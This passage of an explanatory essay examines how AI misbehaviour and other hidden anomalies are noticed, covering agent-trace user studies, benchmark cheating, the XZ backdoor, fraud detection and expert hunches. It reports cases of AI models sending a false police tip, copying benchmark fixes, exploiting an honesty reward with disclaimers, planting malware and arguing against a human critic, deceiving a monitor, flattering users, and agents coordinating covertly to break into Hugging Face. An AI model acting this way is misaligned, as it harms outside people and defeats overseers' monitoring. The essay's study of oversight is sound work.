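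Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police had not known about the tip, and it never reached homicide investigators because the police website had marked it as spam, for reasons officials did not explain. The department called the delay unacceptable. On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unintended action on real websites and assesses their real-world impact as minimal.

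Claude's instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, personal details, purchases and destructive submissions, as ABC News reports, but they did not forbid sending forms in general. A grader who checked only whether Claude had broken an explicit rule could easily have passed the session. Searching for signs of internet access would not have singled it out either, because browsing real websites was part of the job. Someone who read what Claude typed and asked who would receive it would easily see the problem.

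### How well people read an agent's trace

People who read the record can still miss the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent's trace lists its plan and actions, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

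In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in when something went wrong. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, one of nine attempts to order a pizza ended in an error, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the pizza error, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket, although the browser showed only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate, and only three of those six participants noticed. One person saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted it anyway.

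Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. People judged whether finished answers were correct, and they could still open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
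| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. But participants' written comments help explain the low scores. When they approved a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that an agent visited the right sort of page in the right order, but not that it misread the page.

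For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new design did not help them catch more errors. The improvement came from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one.

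The new design did reduce the average time people took to recognise a wrong answer, from 271 seconds to 230. It also made them more confident when they approved a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so where the trace falsely recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the extra confidence.

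Each study had 12 participants, so the estimates of these effects are imprecise. Participants also had to judge a given answer, with a soft limit of five minutes in the last study, so they were checking more than investigating. The results still matter to investigators, who often start from such summaries. A summary based on the agent's account can leave out a section of a page that the agent never opened, as happened in the recipe task. Several participants asked to see what the agent had failed to find and which other routes it could have taken.

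### Scores that hide what happened

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, reduce each run to a score. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test is broken. In the fourth Anthropic incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, so the exercise could not be solved. It tried to abort, but a fault in the testing software prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. A score would have shown only that the model had not found the hidden information, whereas the transcript also showed two faults in the test.

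A pass can be just as misleading. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs from the history of open-source programs. In September 2025, researchers at Meta who had examined agents' logs reported that some agents had looked up later versions of the program, which already contained the fix. A copied fix passes the same tests as an original one, so no one could tell them apart from the scores.

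In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used AI models to help inspect logs from 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks. They found agents that searched online for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and others that misused credit cards in flight-booking exercises.

Reading can reveal similar problems during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. A grader with a rubric item on admitting uncertainty might well have given those disclaimers full marks. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn these habits again.

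### Whether AI readers already do this better

There is a strong case for leaving the reading to AI. Only software could have covered 481 million transcripts, and it found every incident that Anthropic already knew about. AI can also apply fairly subtle criteria. When people at Anthropic reviewed transcripts that an AI grader had scored for biased reasoning, the scores seemed well calibrated. Human readers recognised barely half of the wrong answers in the last Microsoft study. People can also wrongly overrule automated review. Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

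The incidents also exposed weaknesses in AI readers. An AI agent's search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, and an AI monitor accepted a false explanation from the model it was checking. Anthropic's pre-release auditing, which relies heavily on AI, gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits examined situations that people had thought to test, and the company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

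None of this proves that people are better at open-ended reading. No one at Anthropic spotted the January incident by reading transcripts that month, and a problem at OpenAI prompted the decisive question in July. People contributed more narrowly, by recognising that Anthropic might have the same problem and later by doubting the first explanation. An AI model might be able to do both if asked, and AI readers are improving quickly.

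An obvious next step is to ask an AI model to read every transcript and report anything strange, without first specifying what to look for. At 50 million transcripts a week, a model that flagged only one in a thousand would produce 50,000 reports, a thousand times the number of transcripts people at Anthropic are thought to read. A person or another model would then have to decide which kinds of strangeness matter.

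A fair comparison would give people and AI models the same transcripts, with the same open question, and include anomalies that neither had seen described. The published studies compare them on narrower tasks. For now, AI readers are clearly the better choice for finding more examples of a known behaviour. For finding unknown behaviours, it makes sense to have the AI choose varied transcripts for a person to read in full, including some it considered harmless. Otherwise the person never sees the cases the AI fails to recognise.

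## Noticing by people who are doing something else

The readers in the last section all opened a record to review it. The main advantage of incidental noticing over this kind of review is that it doesn't depend on someone picking the right records. People who use a system for their own purposes see whatever it happens to do, including things that every automated check has passed.

People seem likely to notice an anomaly incidentally when they know how something normally behaves, are using it for a purpose, run into a discrepancy that gets in their way, and are free to find out why. This is a hypothesis, and well-documented cases fit it to different degrees.

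Luck mostly affects exposure, since the person has to be there when the anomaly appears. Someone equally lucky who didn't know what was normal would see nothing odd, and someone too busy to follow it up would go back to work. In the formula for extra catches, the conditional catch rate is higher when the person knows what is normal and when the anomaly interferes with their task, and freedom to investigate raises follow-through.

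In experiments on inattentional blindness, the unexpected object rarely interfered with the task, so the results may not show that busy people hardly ever notice anything unexpected. The gorilla walked through the players without touching the ball, so viewers could count every pass correctly without seeing the gorilla. If it had caught the ball, the count would have gone wrong, and more viewers would presumably have wanted to know why.

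### A benchmark with too much noise

On March 29, 2024, Andres Freund, a developer of the database program PostgreSQL, announced that someone had hidden a backdoor in XZ, a compression package used on Linux systems. The backdoor targeted SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer, and probably allowed outsiders to run their own code on affected servers. Freund timed a failed login at 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

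On the day of the announcement, Freund explained in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024) that he had been running very fine speed tests and trying to reduce other activity on the machine to get cleaner results. He said he had not noticed any delay when logging in. SE Radio's *Luis Rodríguez on the SSH Backdoor Attack* (2024) gives roughly the popular version of the story, in which he noticed the extra half second while logging in.

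Freund gave a fuller account to the technology podcast Oxide and Friends (2024). A colleague had written a change to PostgreSQL that might slow down one common kind of work by 1% or 2%, and he wanted to measure the slowdown. His results varied too much from run to run, so he checked whether some background process was using the processor. SSH processes kept appearing. The machine was open to the internet, where strangers constantly try to log in, but attempts with wrong usernames should fail almost at once and use very little processor time.

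A profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, pointed to XZ's compression library, which an SSH login had no reason to use. Freund then remembered that a memory-checking tool had reported strange errors in PostgreSQL's automated tests a few weeks earlier, after some package updates. He had been travelling and had dropped the matter, but now he recognised the same names in the profiler's output and the earlier errors.

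All four conditions hold here. Freund had worked on PostgreSQL for about 15 years, much of it on performance. He needed measurements precise enough to reveal a 1% change, so his work was spoiled by a disturbance that most users of the machine would have ignored. He was also free to investigate it, but only barely. He told the podcast that he stopped and restarted the investigation a couple of times, and that he wasn't sure he would have pursued it without the earlier errors. He said the discovery "required a lot of coincidences".

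Freund said in the announcement that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. A security specialist reading XZ's public source code could easily have missed the backdoor, because the attackers had put one necessary piece only in the packaged releases and disguised the rest as test files. They had also made the backdoor harder to trigger under some debugging tools, but it still ran slowly.

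### A star that no search was built to find

NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of more than 150,000 stars over about four years. Software searched the data for planets, which dim a star slightly each time they pass in front of it. In the Planet Hunters project, volunteers looked at the same data in 30-day graphs and marked anything that looked like a planet.

*Planet Hunters X. KIC 8462852* (Boyajian, LaCourse and colleagues, 2015) describes a star that volunteers picked out in the first few months of data. One dip lasted four days and dimmed the star by only 0.5%, but volunteers called it "bizarre" and a "giant transit" on the project's discussion board. The star later dimmed by about 16% in one event and more than 20% in another. Because the dips had irregular shapes and no regular period, Boyajian and colleagues think most automated searches for planets, paired stars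 or pulsations would probably never have flagged the star.

The volunteers knew what a planet's dip looks like, and the graph in front of them didn't match. This interrupted their task only mildly, because they had to decide what to mark. They also knew that the project welcomed oddities, so this case lies somewhere between incidental noticing and open-ended reading. The discussion board probably mattered more than any volunteer's eyesight, because the observation would have been lost on a form with boxes for "planet" and "no planet".

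According to *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV* (2015), volunteers had noticed the star more than three years before astronomers announced it. Part of the delay was reasonable, because the deepest dips in its brightness did not occur until early 2013.

Once the astronomers knew about the star, they searched the whole dataset for others like it, using a rule that flagged any dip in brightness deeper than 10% that lasted more than about two and a half hours. The search returned over a thousand results, nearly all of them pairs of stars eclipsing each other, stars with large dark spots, or faults in the data. The team examined the rest by eye and found none that resembled the original. So a simple rule could have flagged the star from the start, but only as one of over a thousand candidates, and somebody would still have had to notice that it was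 different.

### Requests for a rare drug

In 1981 Sandy Ford handled requests for drugs that American doctors could not otherwise get, at what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One of these drugs was pentamidine, which treats a pneumonia then found mainly in children with weak immune systems and adults taking drugs that suppress immunity. Schultz and Bloch (2016), in *In Memoriam*, recall that early that year Ford noticed that requests for pentamidine had increased and that the patients were adult men. One New York doctor asked for a second course because the first had not worked, which had never happened before. Two weeks later another doctor told her about five men who had both the pneumonia and Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer. Ford told her supervisor. The men had the disease that later became known as AIDS.

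Ford had no formal medical training, but she had filled these orders for two years and kept careful records, so she knew what an ordinary request looked like. The anomaly appeared as extra work in her job. A hospital doctor was better qualified but might see only one or two such patients, whereas Ford dealt with hundreds of doctors across the country and could see that the cases were accumulating.

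Ford's colleagues wrote this account as a tribute, and her role is easy to overstate. Doctors in several large hospitals were noticing the same infections then. The CDC's first published report, on June 5, 1981, described five men in Los Angeles, while the calls that Schultz and Bloch describe came from New York. The agency would almost certainly have learned of the epidemic without Ford, though perhaps later.

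Automated surveillance could in principle have caught the rise too, but only if somebody had already chosen to track pentamidine and to count adult men separately from children, choices that look obvious in hindsight. One outbreak can't show whether alert clinicians or automated systems find more outbreaks in general. That would take a large set of outbreaks with a record of how each was first detected. Fraud investigators have compiled this kind of data on fraud cases.

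### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds that people committed against their own employers. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases and reports how the frauds were first detected and how long they had typically lasted by then. The table shows the three most common detection methods and two others.

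| First detected by | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Many of them were probably doing ordinary business when they noticed something wrong. For example, a customer might get a bill for goods that never arrived. The ACFE counts frauds discovered by accident separately, and they are rare. That fits the idea that knowing what a normal transaction looks like matters more than stumbling on evidence. But the figures only show who reported a fraud, and some of those people may have heard about it from a colleague, or taken part in it and changed their minds.

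CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* says that tips have come first in every edition for 30 years and are almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits. The figures don't support that wording, because they give each route's share of detected frauds. A company has far more employees, customers and suppliers than auditors, so an individual auditor may well find many more frauds than an individual employee.

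The 3% for automated monitoring is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Some organisations have no such monitoring. Where it works well, it may block a suspicious payment before there is a fraud to investigate, so these successes are not counted. Monitoring also found frauds five months sooner than tips did, which may be because software is quick or because it catches only frauds that leave obvious traces early. The safest conclusion is that people outside the audit department report a large share of the frauds that become known, including many that existing checks had missed.

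### Who reports failures in AI services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

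The difference is partly due to the AI services being newer. Nearly half of them were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. For every 100 incidents that monitors caught, the AI services had about 26 distinct monitors and the other services had about 74. As companies add monitors, the share of incidents that people report should fall, and it may have fallen a good deal since early 2024.

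Some failures will be harder to detect automatically. In 14.5% of the most serious AI incidents, the service ran without any technical error but gave bad answers, or its content filter let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Chen and colleagues note that users often identify these failures. A monitor can easily count failed requests or slow responses, but a fluent, useless answer looks like a success to anyone who doesn't need to use it.

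Reports from people were also false alarms less often (6.6%, against 11.0% for monitors). But staff took longer to resolve them and reassigned them to another team more often (14.3% against 9.3%). A monitor's alert usually names the faulty service and often links to instructions for fixing it, whereas a customer can describe only what went wrong on screen. The human-reported group also includes engineers whose job was to look for faults, so 38.3% is a high estimate of what incidental noticing contributed.

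### One agent and three routes to detection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking test in which some agents acted against real people and organisations. The most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the activity to July 25–28, 2026.

On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring software flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The software monitored general network security, and AISI had nothing that watched the test itself as it ran. In a sense this was the software counterpart of incidental noticing, because a check for one kind of trouble revealed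 another. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs.

The project's maintainer, who was outside the institute, refused the malicious code. Maintainers decide whether to accept proposed changes as part of their job, so this was a routine check, and it succeeded without an automated alert.

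The member of the public was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. Reuters (2026) reports that more than 20 companies had turned him down for summer internships, and that he was looking for software projects to help with so he would have work to show employers. He came across the proposed change, recognised that it contained hidden malware and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent posted two replies insisting that he was wrong. Demir did not know they came from the agent, and he began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to check his suspicion, and then stood by his warning.

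Demir knew enough about code to see that something was off, and nobody was telling him to get back to work. But the malware did not interfere with his task, and he could have moved on to another project and lost nothing. Interference evidently helps people notice anomalies but isn't necessary, at least for someone who is already reading closely.

AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code and mentions that a member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. In the Reuters account, Demir gave his warning first and the maintainer eventually agreed with him. If that account is right, the maintainer might have accepted the change without the warning, so the two people should not count as independent safeguards. AISI observes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance where no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the agent.

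Neither of them could have told AISI what its agent was doing. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker until the institute contacted him. If the network monitoring had not raised an alert, the project would still have been safe, but the institute might have kept running the same test. People who encounter an AI system's behaviour from outside can stop a single action without knowing whom to inform.

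### When users complain that the model has got worse

Users of a commercial model do know whom to tell. In September 2025 Anthropic traced several weeks of complaints about Claude's answers to three bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). In a later post, Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". This was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them.

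Users who complained by submitting a conversation also gave Anthropic's engineers evidence that the engineers could not freely collect themselves. The company's privacy rules limit when engineers may look at people's conversations, especially those the user has not submitted as feedback.

It happened again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new wave of complaints to three changes in its products:

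| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What the company's own checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly worse results, judged acceptable |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Nothing wrong |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 | Nothing wrong |

The bug is the clearest example of a problem that review missed. It passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It made Claude forgetful and repetitive, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Users noticed because they returned to unfinished work and found that Claude no longer remembered the reasons for what it had done.

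Incidental noticing depends on using the same version as everyone else. Anthropic's employees were also using the product for real work, but many of them had a version meant for testing new features. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. The company has since promised to put more of its staff on the exact version the public gets.

User reports are also noisy. Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first it could not easily tell them from the usual variation in feedback, because some users always feel that a model has become worse. In signal detection terms, the complaints had a low d′. Finding and confirming the cause of the bug took over a week. Microsoft's low rate of false alarms from people doesn't measure this noise, because it covers only formal incidents, and most complaints never become one.

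Better automated checks might have caught two of the three faults. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and the related code it needed for context, but the previous model, Opus 4.6, did not. A broader set of evaluations showed that the instruction to write less had lowered one score by 3%. Anthropic ran both of these checks after users had given it a reason to.

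### The chances nobody took

The stories of Freund, Ford and Demir are all successes, which seriously limits what we can learn from them. People rarely write about an engineer who saw an SSH process using too much processor time and went back to the benchmark without investigating. Without knowing how many people had a similar chance and let it pass, we cannot tell whether incidental noticing catches half of all hidden anomalies or one in ten thousand.

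The XZ case itself includes some of the missing failures. The account responsible for the backdoor had discussed supposed fixes for the memory errors on several mailing lists and released a new version to work around them, so other people had seen the errors that Freund remembered and accepted an innocent explanation. Freund had not pursued them either. In the SE Radio interview, Rodríguez and the host ask whether there are similar backdoors that nobody has found. AISI has the same worry about its own past tests, and has begun scanning about 40,000 earlier test samples for behaviour that may have gone unnoticed.

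A fairer measure would start with anomalies found in some other way and check whether anyone nearby had noticed them. The hacking incidents that Anthropic found by searching its transcripts provide a very small sample of this kind. Neither of the two victims it first reached had noticed anything. With two cases and no detections, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only that such organisations notice more than about 78% of intrusions. The result is still discouraging, especially since the victims owned the systems and had every reason to care.

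The four conditions may explain why they noticed nothing. An intruder who copies passwords or reads some rows of a database disturbs no one's task, because everything still works as before. Anthropic's unmonitored agents, by contrast, were discovered because jobs went missing. Incidental noticing is therefore more likely to catch anomalies that break, slow down or clutter something. It is a poor defence against quiet theft and against backdoors that run faster than the one in XZ.

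### How many people are in a position to notice

A low rate of noticing can be enough if many people encounter the same anomaly. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recognising it and following it up, and people act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2% with 20 people, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. This partly answers the objection about survivorship, because incidental noticing can be useful even when most people let the chance pass, provided that new people keep encountering the anomaly and one discovery is enough to expose it.

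The independence assumption is optimistic, as it was for repeated reading by one reviewer. Adding users does not make detection more likely if the anomaly produces no symptom they could perceive. The number of people in a position to notice an anomaly may also be much smaller than the number of users. Many people could have run the compromised versions of XZ, but few of them would have been measuring anything to within 1%.

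Faults in AI companies' products are more likely to be noticed this way when the public uses those products heavily. A fault in Claude Code reaches many programmers, some of whom know their own projects well enough to notice that the model has become forgetful. If an agent works only inside the company, on a cluster that only a few engineers look at, perhaps twenty people could notice a fault, and most of them have other things to do. Companies that keep their strongest models for internal use give up most of this unpaid detection when they know least about how those models behave.

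Automation may also leave fewer people doing the kind of work that anomalies disrupt. Freund found the backdoor because he was running the benchmark himself and the noise annoyed him. A developer who gives that job to an agent gets back a table of averages and has no particular reason to check the running processes. The agent could check them, but whether it would report an unexplained process or just repeat the test until the noise averaged out depends on what its developers have trained and asked it to do.

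## Expert hunches and why warnings are dismissed

Freund started with a specific clue, a process that used too much processor time, but experts often sense that something is wrong before they can point to anything. This kind of hunch is a global impression, formed from the case as a whole, so the expert may not be able to say what the fault is or where it lies. That makes the hunch hard to defend when test results are good. Whether a hunch should override those results depends on how often hunches are right, which researchers have measured mainly in medicine.

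### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists often report that a mammogram looked bad to them the moment it appeared. In a test that Jeremy Wolfe, who ran the 2005 experiment on rare targets, described to WBUR (2016), a team led by Karla Evans showed radiologists mammograms for half a second each and asked whether the woman should come back for further examination. Half of the images contained signs of cancer, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The radiologists were right about 75% of the time. They averaged about 20 years' experience, according to BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016).

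Evans, Haygood and Cooper (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, put the radiologists' d′ at about 1, where 0 is chance. But radiologists who tried to locate the abnormality did no better than chance. This suggests that they were responding to something about the whole image, not just catching a lucky glimpse of a tumour.

The ability depends on expertise. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an earlier experiment by Evans and colleagues in which novices did no better than chance. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, novices still performed at chance with unlimited time, while viewing time made no large difference to radiologists' performance. The effect also appears with chest X-rays. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* cites a study by Kundel and Nodine in which experienced radiologists noticed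 more than 70% of abnormalities in X-rays seen for a fifth of a second.

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, asked 23 specialists to rate 200 such glimpses from 0 (confident normal) to 100 (confident abnormal). They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen image from an abnormal group gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, perfect sorting gives 1, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 0.76.

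| Image | Median AUC against normal images |
|---|---|
| Breast with cancer | 0.81 |
| Healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one | 0.65 |
| Earlier image, passed as normal, with signs visible in hindsight | 0.64 |
| Earlier image with no visible sign of the later cancer | 0.56 |

The last figure is barely better than guessing, but it is statistically reliable, and it concerns cancers that nobody could yet see. Brennan and colleagues also cite studies of women who were recalled because radiologists felt something was wrong but could not locate it. Within three to ten years, those women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop large, aggressive cancers as women who were not recalled.

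The problem with judging at a glance is false alarms. Suppose a radiologist catches 75% of cancers at a glance and wrongly flags 25% of healthy women, and that 60 women in 10,000 have cancer. The radiologist would flag 45 women with cancer and 2,485 without, so only one flagged woman in 56 would have the disease. Being flagged would roughly triple a woman's chance of having cancer, which is a useful reason to look harder, but Wolfe told WBUR that nobody would ever want to screen women this way.

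### Unreliable alone, steady on average

A radiologist may not have the same strong first impression of an image when seeing it again weeks later. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, had 39 specialists rate 160 images after seeing each for half a second, then repeat the task about seven weeks later. A quarter of the images showed cancers, a quarter were normal, and the rest were earlier images of women who were later diagnosed with cancer. Two radiologists had originally read each cancer case and one had missed the cancer, so these cases resemble anomalies that a first review has passed.

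Of the 20 images a reader rated most suspicious, an average of 11 showed cancer and two were normal. Random picking would have given five of each. The 20 rated least suspicious still contained about five cancers, the number expected from random picking. A strong feeling that something is wrong is therefore evidence of a problem, but not having that feeling is very little reassurance.

The same reader often gave the same image quite different ratings on the two occasions. Only 13 of the 39 readers met the usual minimum standard for consistency, and agreement between readers was even lower. But the average of all 39 readers' ratings was almost identical in both rounds, with a reliability of 0.96 out of 1. The images evidently contain a stable signal that each person detects inconsistently. One expert's hunch is weak evidence, but averaging the impressions that several experts record separately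 can give a much more dependable result.

To be useful in a review pipeline, hunches must also contain information that the software lacks. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, using an AI detection tool and 80 mammograms. The tool had an AUC of 0.79, the average first impression of 53 radiologists had 0.76, and the two combined had 0.88. With so few images, the margins of error overlap, and people might add less to a newer tool. Individual radiologists' first impressions also helped much less than the average did. Those from 34 of the 53 improved the tool's performance by varying amounts, and those from the other 19 did not.

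In the same paper, 19 radiologists rated 60 cases both at a glance and in a normal reading. For the cancers, the two ratings were uncorrelated. Multiplying them improved accuracy by about 3% on average, so the full reading apparently left out some useful information from the first look. For normal cases, the two ratings were weakly correlated, which suggests that first impressions also contribute to false alarms.

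### Nurses who are worried

A nurse's hunch usually develops over hours. Many hospitals let nurses call an emergency team because they are worried about a patient, even if the patient's vital signs don't meet the formal criteria.

As with mammograms, many of these alarms are likely to be false when few patients are about to deteriorate. A hospital can tolerate many false alarms because examining a patient does far less harm than missing a crisis.

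The accuracy of a nurse's worry is harder to measure than that of a radiologist's glimpse. A worried nurse calls a doctor, who may move the patient to intensive care partly because the nurse is worried, so the worry can help cause the transfer that is then taken to confirm it. Nurses also see the vital signs, so they may be right without noticing anything that a monitor would have missed.

### How an expectation breaks

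Accuracy figures don't explain what happens in the expert's mind. The psychologist Gary Klein has studied this for decades by looking at how firefighters, nurses and soldiers make decisions. In 2005, Klein, Pliske, Crandall and Woods defined problem detection as the process by which people first become concerned that events may be taking an unexpected and undesirable direction.

Klein and colleagues found that the incidents they had collected did not fit an older theory, which held that people recognise a problem once discrepancies accumulate past a threshold. What counts as a discrepancy depends on what a person expects, and those expectations come from their current explanation of the situation. Someone with a different explanation, or with too little experience to expect anything in particular, sees no discrepancy.

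In one of Klein's best-known cases, an expert sensed that something was wrong before he could explain why. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, and only Klein's questioning brought out the details that had not matched his expectations.

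Another of Klein's cases concerns a premature baby. A trainee nurse noticed that the baby was rather sleepy, her temperature was slightly low and a small heel prick kept bleeding, but had an innocent explanation or a simple remedy for each sign. An experienced nurse walking past thought the baby looked wrong, checked her and alerted a doctor. The baby had a serious infection. The experienced nurse had put together signs that the trainee could also see but had considered separately.

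People explain discrepancies away because the innocent explanation is usually right. The mistake is to judge each sign separately. Suppose a problem occurs in one case in a thousand, and a given sign is three times as likely when the problem is present as when it is absent. One such sign raises the chance of a problem to 0.3%, which hardly justifies an alarm. Four independent signs together raise it to about 7.5%. A person who finds an excuse for the first sign and then forgets it starts again from one in a thousand when the second appears.

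Klein's evidence comes from interviews after the event, mostly about memorable incidents. It can show how a successful hunch might work but not how many hunches fail. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation has to contain regular cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Radiologists who read thousands of mammograms and learn the biopsy results meet both conditions fairly well. People who test AI models meet them less well, since each new model behaves differently and the testers may never learn whether a vague impression was right.

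### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is the clearest public case of an AI company weighing testers' hunches against its metrics. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fixed test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

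OpenAI considered holding back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" but decided to release it, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly behaving badly. It was flattering people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

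Lambert is more sympathetic in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). Models that seem weird are common during development, and it can be very hard to work out what is off about them. Testers may start to suspect that they are talking themselves into an opinion. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so letting a gut feeling overrule hundreds of those scores goes against their training.

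But those scores were less independent than they looked, because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the live test also counted those ratings. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. The testers were judging it by a different standard. They knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. So their doubts deserved more weight than one vote against several hundred.

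The testers had at least partly recognised the anomaly, so in the formula for extra catches, the process failed at follow-through. "Slightly off" also gave the decision-makers little to investigate, and asking for specific examples might have helped. A tester who had to pick out the three worst-feeling replies might have noticed that all of them agreed with the user. The team could then have asked the model the same question while posing as users with opposite opinions and compared the answers, perhaps in an afternoon.

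After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the live tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Several warnings preceded the intrusion into Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, and most were far more concrete than a hunch. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

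| Date (2026) | What people or monitors saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The company has described no action from this time |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
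| July 4–5 | An internal service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents regained internet access and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face's systems | The company did not detect the intrusion |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
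| July 19–20 | Another security alert | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to the intrusion |

One team had seen the message board in May, and the June responders had traced activity to it, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. As in the premature baby's case, nobody combined the signs, though here they were spread across several groups of people and six weeks.

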